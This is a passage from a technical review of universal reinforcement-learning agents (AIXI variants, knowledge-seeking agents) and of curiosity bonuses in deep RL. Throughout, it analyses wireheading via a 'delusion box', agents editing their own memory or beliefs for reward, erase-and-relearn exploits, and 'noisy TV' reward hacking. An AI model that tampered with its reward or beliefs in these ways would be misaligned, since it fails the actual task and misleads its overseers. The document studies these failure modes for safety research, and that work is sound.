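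A hedonistic agent scores its gains by its later, altered beliefs. Only this kind of agent would prefer to keep forgetting, and only if it ignored erasures. A realistic agent can see from its present beliefs that repeating the experiment will teach it nothing new, so it performs the other two experiments instead.

Aslanides and colleagues informally describe KL-KSA as getting a reward for reducing its uncertainty. If that were the whole rule, with no penalty for increases in uncertainty, the agent would have a reason to create more uncertainty to reduce. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines information gain in terms of entropy, which avoids this problem if the definition covers memory erasures as well as observations. The agent would then lose exactly as much reward from each erasure as it gained by relearning.

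The divergence definition is more dangerous if it covers erasures, because a divergence cannot be negative. In the earlier example, falling from 90 per cent confidence to 50 per cent gained 0.74 bits. Returning to 90 per cent gains another 0.53 bits, so the agent would score higher for forgetting than for learning. If it had started out completely certain, its score for forgetting would be infinite. The two definitions therefore stop agreeing on average once an agent can edit its own beliefs.

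The 2011 knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to erase and relearn, because it doesn't add up gains along the way.

A related problem arises when an agent is rewarded for what it believes. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, describe a cleaning robot that gets more reward the tidier it believes the room to be. If the robot can edit its memory, it may write in the belief that brings the most reward, or replace its updating rule with one that reaches the same conclusion whatever the evidence. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a perfect Bayesian updating rule would remove this incentive. In their grid simulations, agents that planned far enough ahead consistently took shortcuts that corrupted their rewards or observations, but the simulations included no shortcuts that altered beliefs.

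The robot's goal is to hold a particular belief, so it needs to corrupt its beliefs only once. An agent that adds up its information gains would have to keep changing its beliefs forever.

An agent can also get stuck relearning by accident if a fault wipes its memory each time it completes an experiment. If none of its hypotheses includes memory loss, it will expect to gain one bit every time and keep repeating the experiment, much as the deterministic agent in Theorem 3 repeats its losing action. Scoring by present beliefs would not help, because the fault restores the beliefs that made the experiment seem worthwhile. A reliable watch would at least show that some steps were missing. Neural networks can lose knowledge even without a fault. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) argues that forgetting results from how any adaptive system updates its beliefs.

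## Universal learners that predict their own actions

Because AIXI's hypotheses predict only percepts, none of them can describe a change in its policy. Since 2015, researchers have tried several ways to fix this by having the agent predict its own actions as well. These approaches keep the universal prior and the perfect memory, and they leave far more of the agent outside the world than space-time embedding does.

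### One prior for actions and percepts

The most direct attempt is joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter define and analyse. It applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole history, as if a single program had printed both the actions and the percepts. Its prediction for the next percept is

$$\xi^U(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\sum_i w_i(h\,a_t)\;\nu_i(e_t\mid h\,a_t)$$

where $h$ is the history so far, $\nu_i$ is a hypothesis about the whole history, and $w_i(h\,a_t)$ is its weight once the agent has taken account of $h$ and the action $a_t$. In AIXI, a hypothesis keeps its weight by predicting percepts. In joint AIXI, it also has to predict the actions.

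Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent will go left with probability 0.8 and there is food in the building. Under the second, it will go left with probability 0.2 and there is no food. When joint AIXI considers going left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.8, so the agent becomes more confident that there is food, and when it considers going right, it becomes less confident. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the world. Otherwise, joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, alternating between maxima and averages.

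### A world that copies each action

Joint AIXI's hypotheses still don't include its own way of choosing actions, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to prove anything useful about its actions. They therefore assumed the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and asked whether joint AIXI would still learn to predict its percepts.

Joint AIXI can fail to learn even a very simple environment. In one example, the agent chooses 0 or 1, and the environment returns the same number as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier theorem about predicting selected bits of a sequence to show that, for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the rule that the reward copies the action. At infinitely many steps, the probability it gives to the correct reward is at least some fixed amount below 1.

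These shortfalls compound. Suppose the rule takes 10 bits to describe. AIXI's prior then gives the correct series of rewards a probability of at least about 1/1,000, however long the series is. If joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of only 0.9 at infinitely many steps, its probability for the series falls below 1/1,000 after 66 of those steps and continues towards zero. In technical terms, joint AIXI's mixture does not dominate AIXI's. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture does not dominate joint AIXI's either, because a record of past actions should sometimes help with prediction.

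The failure disappears if the agent normalizes its predictions, dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of those probabilities. If joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.001, the normalized probability of the correct reward is about 0.999. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with this change, the agent's predictions converge to the truth in every computable deterministic world, whatever actions the agent takes. They doubt that the result extends to worlds with randomness, but the question is open.

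Since normalization is enough to fix joint AIXI's predictions in the copying world, the lost probability must be going to the possibility that no reward arrives, rather than to the wrong reward. If missing probability represents the chance of death, as Martin and colleagues interpret it, joint AIXI correctly predicts what it will see if it survives but never stops expecting that it might die. Normalizing removes that expectation, along with the agent's only built-in way of representing death.

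The failure theorem applies to a specially constructed sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI's own actions are also incomputable, so it might choose such a sequence, but nobody has shown that it would. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

They also mention a mixture that avoids the problem by keeping the joint hypotheses but weighting them only by how well they predict percepts. This mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's. But it no longer treats the agent's past actions as evidence, and using them as evidence was the reason for predicting them.

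### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

A better solution is to give the agent hypotheses that are as powerful as it is. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) explains why this is difficult. A universal predictor must not get stuck when one of its hypotheses runs forever, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a program will finish. But a halting oracle works only for ordinary programs, and a predictor that consults one is no longer an ordinary program, so it is again more powerful than anything it can predict.

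Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a program $T$, given an input $x$, will print the symbol $\alpha$ with a probability greater than $p$. If $q_\alpha$ is the probability that the oracle assigns to that symbol, its answer is

$$O_\alpha(T,x,p)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{yes}) & \text{if } p<q_\alpha\\ 0\ (\text{no}) & \text{if } p>q_\alpha\\ \text{possibly random} & \text{if } p=q_\alpha\end{cases}$$

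The last line prevents a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program will print $\alpha$ with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. A definite yes or no would be wrong. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program prints $\alpha$ exactly half of the time, so neither answer is false.

The oracle also handles programs that may never finish. Suppose a program prints $\alpha$ with probability 0.5, prints $\beta$ with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs, so $q_\alpha$ may be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and $q_\beta$ is $1 - q_\alpha$. An agent can then estimate $q_\alpha$ without running the program by asking the oracle whether it is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to within about 0.001.

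Reflective AIXI is AIXI with hypotheses that can consult a reflective oracle. Its own policy is a program of the same kind, so its hypotheses include worlds that contain a second reflective AIXI. This restores realizability and removes the reason to treat the agent's actions as an adversary's. The oracle redistributes all missing probability, so reflective AIXI, like the normalized joint AIXI, cannot use missing probability to represent death. A hypothesis would have to describe death as an endless series of blank percepts with a reward of 0, which gives death the same value as missing probability would.

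### What limit computability provides

No program can act as a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Reflective AIXI therefore has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time and gets closer to the ideal policy the longer it runs. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a stronger result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI.

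*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses this oracle to study several agents playing a game together. The agents do not know the rules and may not know at first that there are other players. Each uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs, acting for a while as if it were true, and then picking again. In any computable game, the probability that a given player is responding nearly optimally to the others tends to 1.

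But limit computability doesn't bound how long the answers take to converge, or how wrong they may be when a real machine has to act. The guarantee of consistent beliefs applies only to the ideal agent, so a machine that stops computing after an hour may have inconsistent ones. Wyeth and Hutter consider the need for unlimited computation a serious limitation, and say it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat its own repeated self-improvement.

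Agents that model one another must also share an oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they may distribute missing probability differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same one, though they suggest the assumption might suit members of a common culture. A single oracle is easier to defend when one agent uses it to predict both itself and its world.

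### Planning with a model of oneself

Reflective AIXI takes it for granted that it will go on following its own policy. Self-AIXI, introduced by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, has to learn what its policy is. It has one mixture of hypotheses about the environment, $\xi$, and another about its own policy, $\zeta$. It chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

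where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes the action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as $\zeta$ predicts. AIXI searches through every possible future plan, whereas Self-AIXI looks for the best next action and relies on its self-model for the rest. Each choice is at least as good as what the self-model expected, and the self-model then learns from that choice.

Catt and colleagues were mainly interested in efficiency. Programs such as MuZero, which plays board games, already train a network to predict the moves a search would select, so they need less searching later. In experiments with simplified versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

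The paper proves, under two assumptions, that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. The first is that the agent's true policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues gave no example of a set of policies for which this holds, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one with reflective oracles. The second is a technical condition on how the agent would perform after actions it does not normally take. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this condition practically assumes the conclusion.

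Wyeth illustrates the problem with an agent on an island. The agent can stay or jump into the water, where it can either swim to a better island or let itself sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, swimming across is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI jumps, because it assumes that it will make the best choice once it is in the water. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50 per cent probability to swimming after it jumps, jumping is worth 0.45, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum.

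*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) removes the second assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally pick a random action. The paper proves that this version eventually gets within a small margin of the best possible reward, as long as the true environment and the agent's own policy are among its hypotheses. It also proves a similar result for a new agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. AIQI predicts how much reward will follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

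Random exploration gets the agent off the island, but it sometimes makes the agent sink too. For AIQI to come within 0.1 of the maximum when the discount factor is 0.9, the theorem allows at most one random choice in 1,000 steps. At that rate, if there are two actions and one is always fatal, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 2,000 steps. The agent's death does not violate the guarantee, which compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, because no policy can gain anything after the agent has drowned.

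### Universes that contain the agent

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines joint AIXI's single prior with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. The resulting agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts all its later actions and chooses the next action that it expects to lead to the most reward. Wyeth shows that with a reflective oracle, it makes little difference whether an agent has one joint prior or separate priors for itself and its environment, because each approach gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability the other gives it. An agent that starts out believing it is separate from its environment can therefore learn that it is not, and vice versa.

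Self-reflective AIXI's advantage over AIXI is clearest in an example that Wyeth credits to Samuel Alexander. A robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its computer. Suppose working in the corridor earns 0.5. Working in one of these rooms earns 0.8 if the robot acts as planned, but half the time the radiation makes it do something useless, which earns nothing. AIXI keeps returning to the room because it assumes it will act as planned, and so values the room at 0.8. Self-reflective AIXI can learn that its actions in the room go wrong, value the room at 0.4, and stay in the corridor.

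Wyeth also tried to prove that the agent would act almost optimally if it was confident enough that it would keep following its own decision rule. The post now marks this theorem as broken because the agent, like the one on the island, may underestimate the value of actions it would not normally take. An agent that plans all its future actions ignores possible interference with them, but allowing for interference may make it doubt itself when nothing is wrong.

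Meulemans and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, independently reached a similar design in November 2025, which they call embedded universal predictive intelligence. Its hypotheses are "universes" that each describe the agent together with its environment, and they include every computable universe. To make the agent's beliefs consistent, the team constructed a "reflective universal inductor", a predictor that can make predictions about universes containing agents that use the same predictor. It is an alternative to a reflective oracle.

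Their main interest is in how agents deal with one another. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. If an agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $3p$ from cooperating and $p+5(1-p)$ from defecting. It cooperates if $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. An agent that considers its choice independent of the other player's always defects.

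The universal prior favours this kind of reasoning. If an agent's program takes 100 bits to describe, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 200 bits, while describing two copies takes about 100 bits plus a short instruction to repeat the program. The prior therefore strongly favours universes with copies until evidence counts against them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

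*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, describes this framework as addressing both AIXI's inability to see itself as embedded and its inability to consider other AIXI agents. The second claim is well supported, but the first depends on what "embedded" means. The agent can predict its own behaviour, but the framework does not account for the computation needed to make those predictions.

### Which agents would smash the processor?

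The earlier lever example shows how much these designs differ. In that example, smashing the processor earns 0.1 more than working but makes the robot pull the bad lever afterwards. Suppose each agent has seen similar accidents and has learned as much about them as its hypotheses allow. The values below follow from the agents' definitions.

| Agent | What it assumes about its next action | Value of working | Value of smashing |
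|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | It will choose the best one | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Reflective AIXI | It will follow its present policy | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Self-AIXI | Its self-model is correct | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Its joint prediction is correct | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Joint AIXI may be the most surprising case, because some of its hypotheses correctly predict that it will pull the bad lever. But its planner takes a maximum over the next action, so it also evaluates pulling the good lever after the smash. Hypotheses that rule out that action have no weight in the calculation. Predicting its own actions therefore does not help an agent unless its planner relies on the predictions. Meulemans and colleagues allow for both full planning and methods that rely on a learned policy, so their framework does not by itself determine what the robot would do.

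The last two agents resemble the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues, which take into account that a different policy may choose their later actions. They can also learn what a modification will do, an ability that the safety theorem for realistic agents assumes. However, like Wyeth's modified version of AIXI, they need harmless incidents to learn from before the first serious accident.

The safety theorem does not apply to Self-AIXI. It requires an agent that starts with an optimal policy and an environment that does not react to the agent's code. Self-AIXI is initially uncertain about its own policy, and Kim and Lee's guarantee assumes that the same decision rule runs at every step. Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI has a safety advantage because people could inspect its self-model separately from its beliefs about the world. That might help people notice a planned modification,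 but it would not remove the agent's reason for making one.

None of these agents predicts the physical effects of its own thinking. In a game devised by Nate Soares, a box lets an agent take one prize, or all ten if it can solve a very hard computing problem. A thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent's computer gets too hot. Wyeth thinks a practical approximation of AIXI could learn from experience that long calculations produce heat. But the ideal agents do unlimited computation outside the world, so their thinking produces no heat for the thermometer to detect. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to explain how an agent should use limited computing power. He warns that a theory of unlimited embedded agents risks being a "theory of nothing", because all real agents in a limited universe are limited themselves.

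### The delusion box still pays

Ring and Orseau's argument about the reward-seeking agent assumes only that the reward is part of the percept and that the agent assigns a high enough probability to the delusion box existing. Every agent in this section tries to maximize a reward it receives in its percepts, so each has the same reason to use the box. The only difference for agents that treat their actions as evidence is that the relevant probability is conditional on the agent trying to use the box.

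Self-prediction can delay the decision to use the box. The earlier threshold of about 8 per cent, for an agent that earns 0.9 per step without the box, assumes that the agent will keep using it. If Self-AIXI predicts that it will go back to work after one step, it compares a gain of 0.1 with a loss of 0.9, and must be 90 per cent sure of the gain. The island problem arises in the same way, but here the agent's uncertainty about its own future actions helps its designers.

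The delay does not last if the agent explores, because a random action will eventually switch the box on and the agent will see the result. Kim and Lee's theorems then apply to the box as they do to any other source of reward. Suppose the box gives 1 per step, honest work gives 0.5, and the box is always available. An agent within 0.05 of the best possible value must spend at least 90 per cent of its future on the box, with later steps weighted less. Any proof that an agent eventually collects nearly all the available reward also proves that it will eventually use such a box.

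Including the agent's policy in the world it predicts therefore does nothing to prevent wireheading. It may make the agent better at wireheading, because an agent that can foresee damage to its policy can protect the policy that keeps producing the false reward.

### What a knowledge-seeking version would have to count

A knowledge-seeking goal might avoid the box, as it did for the dualistic agents, but researchers have paid little attention to combining it with self-prediction. Catt and colleagues list knowledge-seeking agents among earlier extensions of AIXI, and Kim and Lee suggest knowledge-seeking exploration for AIQI as future work. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) reinterprets Self-AIXI's objective in terms of empowerment, roughly the influence an agent has over what it will later observe. But an agent can seek influence without seeking knowledge, and the paper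 notes that Self-AIXI must still explore enough to get accurate data about the world.

One could give self-reflective AIXI the utility function of KL-KSA, which rewards information gain. The agent's hypotheses describe its own actions as well as its world, so it could then change its beliefs, simply by acting. The definitions suggest that this is a new difficulty, though nobody appears to have analysed it.

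Suppose the agent wants to know whether the room behind a door is red or blue. It gives equal weight to two hypotheses. Under the first, the room is red and the agent presses a certain button 90 per cent of the time. Under the second, the room is blue and the agent presses the button 10 per cent of the time. If it presses the button, it becomes 90 per cent confident that the room is red. Its uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so it gains 0.53 bits without opening the door. A second press would make it about 99 per cent confident.

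If the agent behaves differently in the two universes, pressing the button is evidence about which one it is in. But if it presses the button only because pressing scores well, it would do so in either universe, and its new confidence is unjustified. It would have deceived itself without altering any of its percepts. With a reflective oracle, the agent has an accurate hypothesis about its own behaviour, which should eventually outweigh the others. Once the agent can predict its own choice, it learns nothing from making it. Joint AIXI has no such hypothesis, so it might never correct the mistake.

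The agent could avoid the problem by counting only what it learns from each percept after it has taken its action into account. Pressing the button would then score 0, opening the door would still score well, and the original argument against the delusion box would apply again. But the agent would still need an accurate memory and beliefs that nothing in the universe could edit, and predicting its own actions does not protect either of these.

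## Curiosity bonuses in deep reinforcement learning

The knowledge-seeking agents in AIXIjs explored small mazes, using hypotheses that programmers had written for them. Engineers who want a machine to explore a video game or a building use a cruder method. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns the agent's policy by trial and error, and the engineers add a curiosity bonus to the reward that comes from the environment:

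$$r_t=r_t^{\text{outside}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{bonus}}$$

The learning system computes the bonus itself, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without outside reward, the agent pursues only the bonus, which makes it the closest practical counterpart to a knowledge-seeking agent.

### How the bonuses work

| Bonus | What it measures | Closest universal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | How badly a network predicted the next observation | Shannon-KSA |
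| Random network distillation | How badly one network imitates another, fixed network on the latest observation | The 2011 agent in a deterministic world |
| Ensemble disagreement | How much the predictions of several networks differ | KL-KSA |
| Information gain | How far an observation should change the system's beliefs | KL-KSA |
| Learning progress | How much a network's predictions have improved | KL-KSA |

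Prediction error is the oldest of the five. A network predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action, and the bonus is the squared difference between the prediction and what the agent then observes. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) equates this with surprise, $-\log p$, for a network that always assumes the same spread around its prediction. Shannon-KSA also uses surprise as its utility, but it averages over many hypotheses, while the network makes a single prediction. Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents outscored random play in 70 or 75 per cent of the Atari games, depending on the screen encoding.

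Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced random network distillation (RND), which uses an easier prediction problem. A network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce the list. The second network's error is usually large for observations unlike those it has trained on, and the right answer never depends on chance. The 2011 agent also relies on determinism, because surprise always indicates ignorance in a deterministic world. But RND measures ignorance about an arbitrary function of single pictures rather than about the world. It explores well in practice. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. However, a screen of white noise can supply RND with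 new pictures forever.

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained five networks on different samples of the agent's experience and used the variance of their predictions as the bonus. The variance is low in familiar places. With enough data it also becomes low for noise, because each network learns to predict the average image, even though that prediction is still wrong for each individual image. KL-KSA's expected gain is likewise zero when its hypotheses agree. The agent can also calculate the variance before it acts, as KL-KSA can with its expected gain.

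The match fails because disagreement takes no account of how noisy a place is. Suppose the networks predict a single number, their predictions have variance $V$, and the number itself has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected information gain is then at most

$$\tfrac12\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{V}{\sigma^2}\right)\ \text{bits}$$

An estimate of an average from $n$ samples has a variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. A quiet place with a noise variance of 1, visited once, therefore produces the same disagreement ($V=1$) and earns the same bonus as a noisy place with a variance of 100, visited 100 times. But the information gain is up to 0.5 bits in the quiet place and only 0.007 bits in the noisy one. An ensemble's bonus for visiting noisy places does shrink with repeated visits, but more slowly than KL-KSA's would.

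Some methods estimate information gain more directly by keeping approximate Bayesian beliefs about a network's weights. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes these methods as computationally demanding and hard to scale to images. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) uses an ensemble instead. Ordinary ensemble disagreement gives a full bonus to each of two steps in a plan, even if both would reveal the same information. CIG subtracts whatever the earlier steps would already have revealed. If both steps have a disagreement of 1 and the noise term is 0.1, the repeated information counts for only 0.09. KL-KSA doesn't need this correction because it updates its beliefs at each step of the plan.

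An ensemble is still a very small set of hypotheses. Learning which of five networks is right provides at most $\log_2 5\approx 2.3$ bits, and a single observation could provide all of them. Joseph and colleagues changed their formula to avoid this, but the result is no longer a formal bound on information gain. The formula also uses one noise estimate for the whole world, whereas each of KL-KSA's hypotheses can predict different noise in different places.

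Learning progress takes less computation than information gain, but its simplest version is a flawed substitute because it gives a bonus for noise, which cannot be learned. This version takes a network's error on an observation before a training step and subtracts its error on the same observation after the step. Suppose a pixel is black (0) or white (1) at random, and each training step moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the value the network has just seen. If the prediction is 0.5 and the pixel is white, the prediction moves to 0.55 and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The bonus is 0.05, although the pixel's next value is no easier to predict. The bonus for noise continues to average 0.05 however long training lasts, while the bonus for a pixel that never changes shrinks to nothing.

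Hou and colleagues avoid this by testing the network on observations it has not yet trained on. A second network predicts the error that the first network's previous version would have made, and the bonus is this predicted error minus the current version's error. They prove that the bonus is zero exactly when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of it. The proof assumes Gaussian noise of the same size everywhere. It also sets no upper limit on the bonus, so a large bonus need not mean the network has learned much.

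### A television with a remote control

Curious agents' attraction to noise was already an old problem when deep learning arrived. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that tries to predict every pixel will never predict the leaves correctly, so it will stay curious about them. The paper's remedy is to predict only features of the scene that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent. A network learns these features by learning to infer from two successive observations which action the agent took. The leaves move whatever the agent does, so representing them doesn't help the network infer the action.

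The remedy fails when the agent causes the noise. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this in a three-dimensional maze with nine rooms. The agent could walk forward, turn 15 degrees to either side or stand still, and it got a reward of 1 for reaching the room farthest from its starting point. It never found that room without a curiosity bonus, but with one it usually learned to get there every time. The experimenters then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel.

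The television drastically slowed learning, both for agents that used features they could affect and for agents that used random features. With enough training, some of them still learned to reach the goal consistently. The theory of Shannon-KSA predicts that agents will be drawn to the television, but not that they will learn to leave it. These agents were also rewarded for reaching the goal, so the experiment does not show whether a purely curious agent would ever have stopped changing channels.

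Burda and colleagues had not seen the problem in ordinary games, so they built the maze to produce it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies television-watching as reward hacking, because the agent maximizes the total reward it was given but learns nothing of value.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) designed a simpler test that measures what the agent learns. Their world is a 30 × 30 grid in which each cell shows a picture of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's picture never changes, while in the other half, each cell shows a new random picture at every visit. The agent starts on the boundary and moves for 35,000 steps while a network learns to predict the pictures. The table gives the network's final error on the learnable half, averaged over five runs.

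| How the agent chose where to go | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| RND, applied to the pictures | 6.84 |
| Preference for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| At random | 2.35 |
| RND, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus a learned noise level | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A network that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07. The network of the agent driven by prediction error therefore learned practically nothing about the learnable half of the world. RND did almost as badly when it received the pictures, although its prediction problem contains no randomness. It did much better when it received the agent's position, because the grid has only 900 positions. RND's advantage therefore depends on whether noise reaches the network's input.

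One-step learning progress did worse than moving at random. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on a single noisy sample. They also note that random movement is unusually effective here, because the grid has no walls and an agent moving at random soon reaches the learnable half.

Their own method trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much error will remain after the first network has trained on a cell. The bonus is the current error minus the critic's prediction. By step 400, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells was within 5 per cent of the true figure, long before the first network had learned the pictures. In the last 5,000 steps, the agent spent 71 per cent of its time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method in larger worlds.

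### What newer methods achieve against noise

Hou and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to offering agents a delusion box that produces random observations. A simulated car explores a valley, and the agent observes the car's position and speed. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces the observation with random numbers. The experimenters measured how much of the valley each agent explored over five runs.

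| Bonus | Explored without noise | Explored with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 91% | 13% | 86% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33% | 13% | 60% |
| RND | 46% | 28% | 38% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% | 33% |
| Learning progress on new observations | 77% | 67% | 12% |

The second bonus comes from *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). Its network estimates how noisy each outcome is, and the system subtracts that estimate from the prediction error. In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, Hou and colleagues found that this bonus took about 400 steps to fall to zero for random transitions, compared with about 150 for their own bonus. Until it fell, the bonus favoured those transitions, so a slow estimate can make an agent waste a lot of time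 on noise.

Learning progress also did best in two noisy versions of a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. The agent reached 1,434 of them when one wall displayed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing still replaced its view with a random photograph. In the maze without noise, learning progress did slightly worse than a bonus for places unlike those already visited. This disadvantage was clearer in the valley, where ensemble disagreement explored considerably more than learning progress until the experimenters added noise.

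Joseph and colleagues compared seven bonuses on twelve tasks. In three noisy grid worlds, where the agent had to handle objects in a particular order, prediction error, RND and the methods that reward varied observations almost never succeeded. Only their method and ordinary ensemble disagreement still worked. One of the methods that failed had about twice as many successes as theirs in the same maze without noise.

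Their claim that the two ensemble methods are "immune to the distractor by construction" is too strong. In their maze with a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary disagreement explored less when there was noise, and in the valley it lost a third of its coverage. The theoretical argument covers networks that have already trained on enough noise for their predictions to agree, but the agent has to spend time observing the noise to reach that point.

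Another 2026 method rewards agents using representations that capture which observations tend to occur close together in time. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports that its agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid despite a region of random colours. This was a single check on one grid, so it provides little evidence about noise that the agent controls.

The newest methods are hard to rank because Hou and colleagues, Bhaskara and Wang, and Joseph and colleagues each tested their own proposal without comparing it with the other two. The televisions are also simple, showing random pixels, numbers or photographs. *BAMDP Shaping* points out that an agent with a bonus can ignore a television that flips between a few preset images and still get trapped in front of one that shows an endless series of new ones. KL-KSA might watch such a television too, if its hypotheses disagreed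 about the next image, because it can distinguish information from noise but doesn't consider whether the information is useful.

### When old places look new again

A curiosity bonus should fall as a place becomes familiar. But the network that produces the bonus keeps training, and training on new observations can make it forget what it learned from old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. When this happens, its prediction error for a familiar place rises, and so does the bonus.

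*Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019), a paper on training simulated combat drones, reported that RND mainly learns about places the agent visited recently. Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, documented a clear case in the Atari game Jamesbond. RND's bonus for the opening picture kept rising during training, even though every game starts with that picture and the agent sees it more often than any other.

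To find out why, they trained RND on a random walk through a 10 × 10 grid and tracked its error for the starting cell, which the agent could not re-enter during an episode. The error fell if the agent was returned to the start every 200 steps and rose if it never went back. It also rose if the episodes gradually got longer, because the network then trained on more and more cells between visits to the start. Episodes in Jamesbond also get longer as the agent learns to survive.

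Even slight forgetting can ruin exploration. Hwang and colleagues gave another agent a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of times it had seen an observation, and made it forget a fixed fraction of every count at each training iteration. Without forgetting, the agent reached an average reward of 0.6 in a maze of connected rooms. Forgetting 0.05 per cent per iteration lowered the reward, and forgetting 0.1 per cent reduced it to almost nothing. At the higher rate, the count for an observation seen 100 times, and not seen again, falls to 1 after about 4,600 iterations, which raises its bonus from 0.1 to 1.

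The drone paper's remedy is to store old observations and keep training the network on them. Hwang and colleagues instead save the whole network when the agent enters very unfamiliar surroundings, start a new one, and reload the old one when the agent returns. This improved scores in Atari games with varied scenes. Both remedies help only while the stored data or networks remain intact.

Bonuses that measure progress have the same weakness, which follows from their formulas. Suppose a network's error for a room falls from 1 to 0 while the agent explores it, then climbs back to 1 while the agent is elsewhere. When the agent returns, it can earn the full bonus again. The rise in error is never subtracted, because the system measures progress only where the agent is. Bhaskara and Wang start from a better objective, which adds up changes in error over all past visits. But it counts the second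 visit as a new item, so a network that forgets the room still gets twice the total of one that remembers it.

This is the erase-and-relearn problem of the ideal agents, except that here the erasing is accidental. Hwang and colleagues did not test whether a policy could learn to cause the erasing. Training would not discourage such a policy, since it reinforces whatever behaviour earns the bonus.

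*Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) gives a formula for a learning-progress reward for an agent whose memory and model are part of its own limited physical state. The agent is penalized for observing, acting, computing and maintaining its memory. Because the reward measures improvement only on a recent stretch of observations, an agent could avoid the maintenance penalty by dropping an old memory and later earn a reward for relearning it, minus the penalty for the computation. Csaky proposes experiments but has not run any, so nobody knows whether the penalties would be large enough to remove this incentive.

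### Language models and their own surprise

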